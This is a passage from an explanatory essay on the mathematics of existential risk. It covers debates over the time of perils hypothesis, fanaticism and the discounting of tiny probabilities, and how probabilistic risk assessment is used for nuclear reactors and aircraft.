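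The essay also criticises the use of a single rate of risk when nobody knows the true one. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the Review's rate, the chance is 37 per cent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates instead gives only 0.4 per cent, so using a single middling rate when the true one is uncertain makes a long future look much less likely than it is.

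The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. A reader asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50 per cent, and the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement.

### The exchange of December 2025

On 7 December 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that Thorstad's corrections are too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity can ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills it first. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth a hundredth as much. If there is a 1 per cent chance that people will try to fill space with as many happy lives as possible, the value falls by another factor of 100. An estimate of 10³⁰ future people, itself given a 1 per cent chance of being right, still leaves 10²⁴ in expectation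 after these reductions. The blogger adds that even a civilisation certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years might create vast numbers of happy digital minds first.

A reader of *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replied that the argument is no longer the one that attracted people to the cause. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a large future. The new one also assumes that some technology could remove nearly all other risks, and that people would then create an enormous population. The reader expected these added assumptions to put off many people, including donors, and especially anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

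Thorstad responded on 26 December in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, accusing Bentham's Bulldog and Chappell of the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone who uses the gambit gives a doubtful claim a probability of about 1 per cent, without new evidence, and then argues that the stakes are large enough for even that probability to matter. His example from Chappell was the principle about a 1 per cent credence in high stakes.

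Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes scenarios. Critics of Pascal's wager make the same point when they imagine gods who punish belief. Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. If this also deserved a probability of 1 per cent, extinction might seem preferable. Thorstad would give the carols scenario a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At most 100 mutually exclusive futures can each have a 1 per cent chance, and there are countless possible ones, so he starts detailed claims about the distant future at a very low probability.

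The version of the time of perils hypothesis that produces the largest estimates of the stakes requires that existential risk is very high now, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability of 1 per cent, or even one in 100,000.

David Mathers, a commenter, defended the hypothesis against the comparison with carols. He pointed out that humanity could become safe in many different ways, whereas the carol story is very specific. People also generally want to avoid extinction, and probably always will, so they have a reason to make the world safer, while hardly anyone will ever want endless carols. These are good reasons to think the hypothesis far more likely than the carols, but we can't work out from them whether its probability is 1 per cent or one in a million.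 Mathers thought Thorstad was probably wrong to put it so low, but found the question extremely hard.

Chappell protested that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He objected that *High Risk, Low Reward* calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" as if that were enough to defeat it. Thorstad does reason this way in his guest post about the paper on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog. He says that the hypothesis is unlikely to be true, and infers that there is probably a lasting conflict between believing that the risk is high and believing that reducing it has astronomical value. In the worked example, however, a hypothesis with only a 1 per cent chance of being true still accounts for about 95 per cent of the expected gain.

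Thorstad answered that academic readers understand uncertainty and dislike being told what to think. He had left the probability out of the paper because its arguments did not support any particular figure. Chappell is still right about the paper, because its conclusion needs the probability to be very small and the paper does not show that it is. Thorstad later claimed in a post that the probability is very small, but he still gave no number.

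### Removing zeroes

In the same post, Thorstad describes the strategy of his book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*, as "shedding zeroes". He expects each objection to make longtermist projects look ten, a hundred or a thousand times less valuable, and the objections together, rather than any single one, to leave those projects no better than the alternatives. A defender who answers each objection by saying there is still a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong therefore divides the projects' expected value by a hundred each time.

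How many times a defender can reply this way without losing the advantage depends on the starting number of future lives. With 10¹⁴ lives, AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets, and two such replies reduce that to 0.4 times. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴, AI safety is still more cost-effective after six replies, but not after seven. With Bostrom's 10⁵², it would still be more cost-effective after 20. The benefit to people now alive does not shrink in this way, so the total never falls to zero. This is why Bentham's Bulldog finds the objections trivial and Thorstad doesn't. But the largest starting numbers already assume space settlement and digital minds, so a sceptic will want to reduce them by some orders of magnitude for those assumptions first.

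The objections may also overlap, in which case multiplying the separate doubts together would understate the stakes. Yudkowsky's warning about splitting a claim into many stages applies here, because each probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. A civilisation that has made itself safe for a million years has probably mastered a great deal of technology and has had plenty of time to settle space, so the probability that it has a large population may be much higher than 1 per cent.

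### Evidence about the hypothesis

Chappell and Thorstad agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how probable the time of perils hypothesis is before anyone examines detailed evidence for it. Thorstad thinks its supporters must first justify giving it more than a negligible probability. Chappell considers it just as rash to be almost certain that humanity will never become safe, and says neither side can treat its starting point as the default. He finds it reasonably plausible that civilisation will be stable if it survives the next few centuries.

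Some parts of the hypothesis can be tested. Evidence that people tend to bring new dangers under control once they recognise them would support it, but the record so far is mixed. Astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids, but Ord thinks the risk from nuclear war has risen. For AI, it would be encouraging if developers could show that powerful systems were safe because of their safeguards. However, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their abilities were limited. Fertility trends over the next few decades will also show whether the projections of a shrinking population are right.

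Nobody can observe whether a low risk will last for a million years. The nautilus has survived for a very long time, but it cannot build weapons, so its survival doesn't show that a species able to destroy itself could last as long. The case for such a species' lasting safety has to come from arguments about what would keep it safe, such as an AI system that reliably prevented other catastrophes, or settlements too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. A critic could lower the probability of lasting safety by showing that such an AI system would itself be dangerous, or that distant settlements would be likely to attack one another.

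Such evidence will probably not lead the two sides to agree soon. To raise a credence from one in a million to 1 per cent, a person would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A few decades of good or bad news about AI safety would hardly be that strong. But it could matter to someone whose credence is already near one in 2,000, the point at which the possibility of a long and safe future begins to outweigh everything else in the calculation.

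## The objection to letting tiny probabilities decide

Thorstad disputes the numbers but not the rule of maximising expected value. Other sceptics object to the rule itself. They can accept that 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake and that $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them, and still refuse to let the product of those figures decide where the money goes. They object that the same rule would direct the money to a project with a one in a trillion trillion chance of success if the potential benefit were large enough.

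### From expected value to fanaticism

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently larger good. It follows from maximising expected value if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Saving a million people for certain has an expected value of a million lives. A one in a trillion chance of saving 10¹⁹ people has an expected value of ten million, so someone following this rule would take the gamble, although it will almost certainly save nobody. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the expected value would stay the same if the number of people who could be saved were a thousand times larger.

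Mathematicians met the problem in the eighteenth century in the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Three games in four pay $4 or less. But the game lasts exactly *n* tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays $2ⁿ, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, anyone who maximises expected winnings should therefore sell everything they own to play once.

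A common defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a case where they don't. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin. Heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal and his descendants accept 20 million times, because the prize is so large that each toss has a positive expected value. Repetition helps a driver who wears a seat belt every day, but here heads is so unlikely that humanity will almost certainly get 20 million tails and suffer for a billion years.

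### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

It would be easy to conclude that the rule is simply wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative is hard to accept too. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance by 0.999, which looks like a bargain. After 50,000 trades the ticket promises 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is

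0.999⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

so the person almost certainly dies that night.

A theory can rank the last ticket above the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It can rule out one of the trades, which means that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for losing a thousandth of the chance. They call this timid. Or it can allow each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Someone with preferences like that can end up paying a little for each swap until they hold the ticket they started with.

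Timidity is hard to defend in any particular trade, even though it sounds like common sense. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that saves 1,000 people if a certain raffle ticket wins, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. An improved machine saves 10,000 people, except that in one winning case out of a hundred it saves only 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 in that same case. Each machine seems clearly better than the one before. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who would refuse to trade a 10 per cent chance for a 9.9 per cent chance, however many more people the trade might save, has to reject at least one of those improvements.

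### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who devised the St Petersburg game, suggested in 1714 that people should count very small probabilities as zero. Philosophers call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends it by arguing that always maximising expected utility will sometimes make people very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death.

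Its supporters have proposed very different thresholds:

- The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. He thought reasonable people ignored it.
- The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, which he thought kept nobody awake at night.
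- The mathematician Émile Borel made the threshold depend on how many people were involved. One person could ignore a chance of one in a million, roughly a Parisian's daily risk of dying in a traffic accident. For humanity as a whole he set the limit a billion times lower, at 10⁻¹⁵.
- Monton puts his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and thinks that people may reasonably choose different ones. His is roughly the chance of tossing 51 tails in a row.

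These thresholds give the St Petersburg game a sensible price. It is worth about $13 on Buffon's and $50 on Monton's.

Thresholds work less well in the case of the devil's trades. A follower of Buffon would accept the first 9,205 trades and be left with a ticket that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. A follower of Monton would accept 35,214 and be even more certain to die. Both would then refuse the next trade, whatever the prize. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, close to the threshold, a slightly higher probability matters infinitely more than a larger benefit. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold counts as no better than creating one with a probability just above it. A vague threshold might reduce this problem, but it would not stop people from taking long shots well above it.

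Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can also depend on how finely one divides up the possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, treats this as the first problem with ignoring the improbable. A 10 per cent risk of extinction this century is about one in nine million for any given hour, so someone who applied Borel's threshold of one in a million to each hour separately would ignore the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix called tail discounting, which orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small amount of probability at each end. Kosonen argues that this version would not ignore extinction even if extinction were very unlikely, because better futures and worse ones, with more suffering than happiness, are both fairly likely, which puts extinction somewhere in the middle.

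Risks that each person can ignore may add up across a crowd. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration attended by 100,000 people, and the bullet has a 50 per cent chance of hitting one of them. Each person faces a risk of one in 200,000, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Everyone briefly enjoys the excitement and treats the risk as zero, so the shot seems good for each of them, even though it is as likely as not to injure someone.

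A discounter may also pay to undo an earlier choice. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and a person holds a ticket that gives a 1.5 per cent chance of a large prize, but only if a coin first lands heads. The overall chance is 0.75 per cent, so the person sells the ticket for a penny. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5 per cent, and the person will pay much more to buy the ticket back. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for which small probabilities to ignore leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or to preferences that form a cycle.

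### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on utility, the measure of how much an outcome counts in a decision. For instance, the utility of saving *N* lives could be *N*/(*N* + 10 billion), which approaches 1 as *N* grows but never reaches it. Saving ten billion lives would then have a utility of one half, so no gamble with less than a 50 per cent chance of success could be better than saving them for certain. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply bounded utility, which supports this approach.

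A limit on utility causes trouble when an outcome is already close to it. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion years of happy life is almost as good as a life can get, and compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, heads brings those ten billion years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. A bounded theory can prefer the first, because the extra years add almost nothing to utility and the extra second of misery outweighs them. The limit is meant to deal with tiny probabilities, but it also distorts choices between gambles with 50 per cent chances.

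A bounded theory can still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show a long and happy past, but there is a small chance that an earlier generation forged them to hide past horrors. If the records are true, the world is already close to the theory's upper limit on value, and helping everyone now alive would add almost nothing. The theory might therefore imply that the utopians should choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the records are forged.

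Risk aversion alone is not enough to avoid fanaticism. Suppose a cautious person takes the square root of each prize before multiplying by its probability. To beat a sure good, a one in a trillion chance must then offer more than 10²⁴ times as much, instead of 10¹² times. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory adjusts the probabilities instead. If it squares them, one in a trillion counts as one in 10²⁴, which is still above zero. Under both methods a long shot needs a larger prize to win, but a large enough prize still wins unless utility has a limit.

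Aversion to risk may favour spending on existential risk. Someone who dislikes the prospect of extinction has much the same reason to pay to reduce its chance as a homeowner has to buy fire insurance. Risk aversion counts against such spending when donors care about the chance that their own money makes a difference, rather than about how the world turns out.

Curran (2025) objects to the assumption that enough small benefits to different people must outweigh a large benefit to one person. Many people think that curing any number of headaches could not justify letting one person die. If slightly improving a future person's prospects is more like curing a headache than saving a life, a duty to save someone today might outweigh doing so for any number of future people.

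### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is better than accepting the problems with these theories. In *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), he imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either buy bednets that save one life or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain an enormous number of blissful lives. The research will almost certainly fail, but Wilkinson thinks it could still be the better choice.

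One of his arguments is that if value has a limit, the good of helping someone today depends on how close the world is to that limit, and therefore on how many happy lives there have been. A donor might then need to find out how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint about happy lives in distant galaxies that nobody on Earth can affect.

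Another argument starts from uncertainty about how much good there was in the past, for example in ancient India. If that uncertainty is great enough, the long shot can give the whole of history a better chance of reaching any given level of total value, so even an opponent of fanaticism should choose it. But if they learned exactly how good life in ancient India had been, they would go back to preferring the safe option, whatever they learned. It seems irrational to choose one option while knowing that any answer would make one choose the other.

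In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that the general principle behind this second argument, about respecting what one would prefer after learning more, conflicts with fanaticism itself. Suppose there are two identical St Petersburg games, with prizes in units of value instead of dollars. Whatever the first game pays, the amount is finite, so a fanatic who learned the result would rather exchange it for a play of the second. The principle therefore favours the second game, even though it is no better than the first. Russell found that the principle behind the argument from distant places and times has the same problem. Narrower versions of both principles support fanaticism, but it is no longer obvious why anyone should accept only those versions.

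Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. They imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible, but can choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Reckless descendants would spend nearly everything on the search, and they might never stop, because they might never become completely certain that it was hopeless.

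Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* proposes a compromise on which a reasonable person may be neither fanatical nor consistently opposed to fanaticism. But Beckstead and Thomas show that if people weigh moral theories the way they weigh uncertain facts, even a small credence in a theory on which value is unlimited makes their overall preferences reckless. They regard this as a possible reason to weigh moral theories differently.

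### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, gave a different answer in 2011. He still used expected value but argued that people should not take rough estimates of it at face value. Most projects do a modest amount of good, so if someone estimates that a project is thousands of times better than the rest, a mistake is often the more likely explanation. People should therefore adjust the estimate towards what they would have expected beforehand.

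In the simplest version, both the prior belief about a project's value and the error in the estimate follow normal, or bell-shaped, curves. Let *m* be the average of the prior and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Let *x* be the estimate and *e* the standard deviation of its error. The adjusted estimate is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

If the good done by a dollar spent on bednets scores 1, a dollar spent on AI safety scores 4,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future. When *m* and *s* are both 1 on this scale, the adjusted score for AI safety depends almost entirely on how reliable the 4,000 figure is.

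| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 1.00025 |

This also resolves the mugger case. If the likely error grows in proportion to the promise, a promise of ten billion units adds less to the adjusted value than a promise of 4,000, so making the promise larger makes it less persuasive.

But this result depends heavily on the choice of bell curve. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the prior chance that a project is really 4,000 times as good as bednets is about one in 10^3,500,000, which looks wildly overconfident. The result changes if the bell curves describe orders of magnitude instead. If projects typically differ from bednets by a factor of about three, and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, the adjusted average is about 9 times as good as bednets. AI safety still looks much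 better than bednets, though by far less than 4,000 to 1.

Karnofsky answered the charge of overconfidence by saying that his prior concerned how much better one action is than others, and did not assign a near-zero probability to any particular event. He added that good evidence can overturn a very low probability at once. If someone picks a random number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and announces it, a listener will probably believe the announcement, even though the chance of that number being picked was tiny.

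He agreed with critics that his adjustment does not refute the case for reducing existential risk in general. It counts against a charity that offers little evidence of what it can achieve and relies on the size of the potential payoff, but not necessarily against one with a strong case for its likely impact. He also suspected that people who rely on huge payoffs overlook the indirect benefits of ordinary charity, since a person saved from malaria may go on to help many others.

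To apply the formula, someone must estimate how wrong the original estimate is likely to be. Astronomers can do this for the orbits of asteroids, but for AI the likely error is as much a matter of judgement as the estimate itself. Karnofsky's method is a principled way to reduce weakly supported numbers, but two people can apply it correctly and disagree about whether the adjusted figure is 1.4 or 9.

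### Whether the objection reaches existential risk work

A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is above every threshold that anyone has proposed, as is the 0.1 per cent risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume. The small probability is the chance that a particular person prevents the catastrophe. If a million donors each give $1,000, and the resulting $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it, each donor's chance is 10⁻¹¹. That is far below Borel's threshold for one person but 20,000 times Monton's.

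The table shows how much a donor would have to give for the chance to reach each threshold, if the effect is proportional to the money.

| Threshold | Probability | Gift to AI safety needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $690 million |
| Borel, for one person | 1 in 1 million | $100 million |
| Borel, for humanity | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 cents |
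| Monton | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 cents |

Monton's threshold therefore excludes hardly any donations to AI safety, while the older thresholds exclude nearly all of them. It excludes more donations to other causes. By Kosonen's figures, a gift of $10,000 has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of preventing extinction through pandemic preparedness and a 1 in 33,000 trillion chance through asteroid detection. To reach Monton's threshold, a donor would need to give about $250 to pandemic preparedness or about $165,000 to asteroid detection.

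Kosonen thinks the best objection to longtermism from discounting tiny probabilities to zero is that each person has only a small chance of making a difference, but that this objection fails. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth and a million people each have an interceptor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the chance of success is above 99.99 per cent. If each of them discounts their own chance to zero and saves the small cost of firing, the asteroid hits. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that this creates a dilemma for discounters. If they can take other people's choices into account, then by the same method donors should count what they can achieve together. If they can't, their theory implies that nobody should fire, which is a good reason to reject it.

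Judging people's efforts together has its own problem. It implies that someone with an interceptor should fire it if a million others have one too, but not if theirs is the only one, even though the chance that it works is the same in both cases. It is hard to see why a person who cares only about results should make that distinction.

The dilemma is also much weaker against a very low threshold. If eight billion people each ignored one chance below Monton's threshold, together they would give up a chance of at most about four in a million. Under Borel's threshold of one in a million for a single person, they could together ignore a disaster that they almost certainly could have prevented. Borel's lower threshold for humanity avoids this problem, and even a 10-cent donation counts at that level.

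*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest objection to Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with helmets and seat belts. It agrees that wearing them is not fanatical, because it reduces a person's overall risk, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of something enormous. The objection is correct about arbitrary sacrifices, but whether it is reasonable to pay $1,000 for a 10⁻¹¹ chance depends on how many lives are at stake.

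Someone who discounts tiny probabilities might also ignore unlikely futures with vast populations. Kosonen finds that, even without space settlement or digital minds, AI safety can still do more expected good than bednets if humanity's expected lifespan is at least 265 years. Pandemic preparedness needs about 900,000 years and asteroid detection about 600 million. A limit on value has a similar effect. At Greaves and MacAskill's odds, AI safety does less expected good than bednets if the limit is below the value of 25 billion lives. Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who will act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that on some plausible views about the world the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

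Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tests how far someone can push an argument built from existential risk research. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly disease. The stranger says the brewery that makes the pub's ale is also developing the vaccine and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, and asks Pascal for a pint. Pascal puts the chance that the plague story is true at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint would then make the difference at one in a million. That gives a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives, or ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway. Even allowing for that, the pint would save a tenth of a life on average, so he buys it.

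Monton's threshold would not obviously let Pascal dismiss the argument for buying the pint, because the pint's chance of preventing a catastrophe, one in a quadrillion, is twice the threshold. The threshold helps only if Pascal applies it to the chance that the pint secures the whole long future, which is one in 100 quadrillion after he allows for later extinction. The pint would then be worth little more than its effect on people now alive, or about four hours of one person's life. Kosonen makes the more practical objection that Pascal could give the £2 to an organisation that works on existential risk. At Greaves and MacAskill's odds, that would be more than twenty times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as buying the pint.

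The stranger then warns Pascal that tiny chances of affecting the future will keep deciding his choices for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop takes him past an embassy, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a reckless mood. Pascal hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but the stranger replies that they are unlikely to do so exactly, and that with so much at stake the smallest difference outweighs everything else. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled believing as a child that accidentally splitting an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. The reader said that it would have been hard to justify moving at all without some form of discounting for small probabilities.

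Pascal can reply better with Karnofsky's adjustment than with a threshold. He has no evidence about which shop is more likely to cause a nuclear war, so he should shrink any estimate of the difference in risk to almost nothing, and can then choose by price. Supporters of AI safety research need evidence that it makes a catastrophe less likely if they are to claim more for it than for orange packaging.

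## How engineers analyse rare disasters

Reactor engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster before one had happened. By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and no core had melted. With no meltdowns to count, engineers broke the accident into smaller events, many of which had happened, and combined their probabilities. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

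### Risk as a list of scenarios

Two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the method to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What would the consequences be? Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and an amount of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A certain loss of one life and a one in a million chance of losing a million lives have the same expected loss, but in their view the risks are different.

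Analysts can turn the list into a curve that shows the chance of a loss of any given size or larger. They sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. The table shows points on one such curve from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full PRA of nuclear power. The curve covers deaths soon after an accident but not later deaths from cancer.

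| Early deaths | Chance per year, one reactor | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The expected loss does not show how many people a single accident could kill. By the study's figures, someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year. For the 15 million people within 25 miles of a plant, that comes to 0.003 deaths a year, or about one every 330 years. A hazard that killed exactly one person every 330 years would have the same expected loss, but it would not require an evacuation plan because it could never kill many people at once.

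Kaplan and Garrick thought that even a curve leaves out the analyst's uncertainty about where to draw it. They use "frequency" for how often an accident would happen if the plant could run for millions of years, and "probability" for a degree of belief about that frequency. An analyst can then draw several curves and say, for example, that she is 90 per cent confident the true one lies below the highest. Suppose two people both put the chance that a technology will fail disastrously at 1 per cent. One is confident that technologies like it fail 1 per cent of the time. The other thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they fail 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise expects no failures. A single near miss should alarm the second person much more than the first.

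### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. Either of its two backup pumps can cool the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. An event tree starts with the loss of cooling and branches according to whether each pump works.

| First pump | Second pump | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.0099 | Core safe |
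| Fails | Works | 0.000099 | Core safe |
| Fails | Fails | 0.000001 | Core damaged |

The core therefore suffers damage about once in a million years. The analyst gets the 1 in 100 for each pump from a fault tree, which traces the failure back to its possible causes. Perhaps the pump has no power 1 time in 200, a valve sticks 1 time in 400, and a mechanic has left another valve shut 1 time in 400. Any one of these is enough to stop the water, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets 1 in 100. Where several things must all go wrong together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. This lets engineers estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it never has.

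The multiplication in the last row of the table is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the NRC, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because somebody maintained both of them incorrectly. Suppose that a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps. The chance of losing both is then

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

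Since the reactor needs the pumps once in 100 years, the accident frequency is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or 11 times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If that cause disables all identical pumps, adding a third lowers the frequency by only about 7 per cent, whereas it would make accidents 100 times rarer if the failures were independent. A pump of a different make, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, would help much more.

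Real plants have had failures of this kind. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and disabled backup equipment. Estimates can also differ enormously depending on whether they allow for such failures. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a dispute from around 1969 about the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail. General Electric put it at about 1 in 400 trillion. The staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, put it at 1 in 1,000. A consultant who had allowed for shared causes, such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects, had also arrived at about 1 in 1,000. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

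Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances had the same weakness, since he treated linked events as separate.

### Where the numbers come from

The best data come from the system itself, but new systems have little data. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, lists the substitutes. The designers of the first nuclear power plants used the record of the US Navy's submarine reactors. Structural engineers test model buildings on tables that simulate earthquakes. Analysts also use physical models and ask experts.

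Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions "both essential and controversial". Some experts are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and some shade their answers towards the decision they would like. She advises asking experts only about parts of the problem they have experience of and, where possible, bringing those who disagree together to compare their information and reasoning. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did something like this, and few changed their minds. But they were judging the chance of extinction itself, which nobody has experience of, whereas a reactor engineer can be asked about a part they have worked with, such as a valve.

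Paté-Cornell also insists on keeping the analysis separate from the preferences of whoever will use it. The analyst estimates how likely each loss is, and the decision maker then says how much each loss would matter. Expected loss is enough for someone who cares only about the average, but not for someone who is averse to risk and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. She holds that no attitude to risk is right or wrong. On this view, Monton's proposal to ignore tiny probabilities could be part of a decision but never part of the analysis. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to include rare extremes, and thinks that anyone who decides to ignore a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly.

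PRA is often most useful for identifying which dangers matter. Paté-Cornell studied patients having safe operations such as knee surgery, about 1 in 10,000 of whom suffered brain damage or death from the anaesthetic. The hospitals were most worried about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol, but she attributed most of the risk to ordinary distraction and incompetence. Making practitioners requalify regularly would cut the risk by 23 to 29 per cent, and training them on simulators would cut it by 16 per cent. A hospital could act on that ranking even if the 1 in 10,000 figure were somewhat wrong.

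Her work on the space shuttle produced an absolute figure that can be checked against the flight record. She and a colleague estimated that the heat-shield tiles contributed about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the shuttle on each mission, out of a total risk of roughly 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, one of them after debris damaged its heat shield at launch.

### Limits fixed in advance

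An acceptance criterion is a level of risk, fixed before the analysis, above which an activity is not permitted. Regulators apply numerical limits with varying strictness. An NRC paper (1997) gives an objective of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and mentions a proposed guideline of one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years. These goals are meant to define "how safe is safe enough", but they do not replace the NRC's detailed regulations. The reactor in the example above would meet the core-damage objective even with the shared cause.

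Aviation uses a much lower limit. The US rule on aircraft systems, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". European guidance quoted by the training company Sassofia (2024) sets this at no more than one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from a target of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total.

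The aviation authorities do not rely on that number alone. Under the US rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and under the European guidance, designers should assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US regulator, the FAA, exempts emergency exits and lighting from the calculation because evacuations happen in too many different ways for anyone to work out a probability. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

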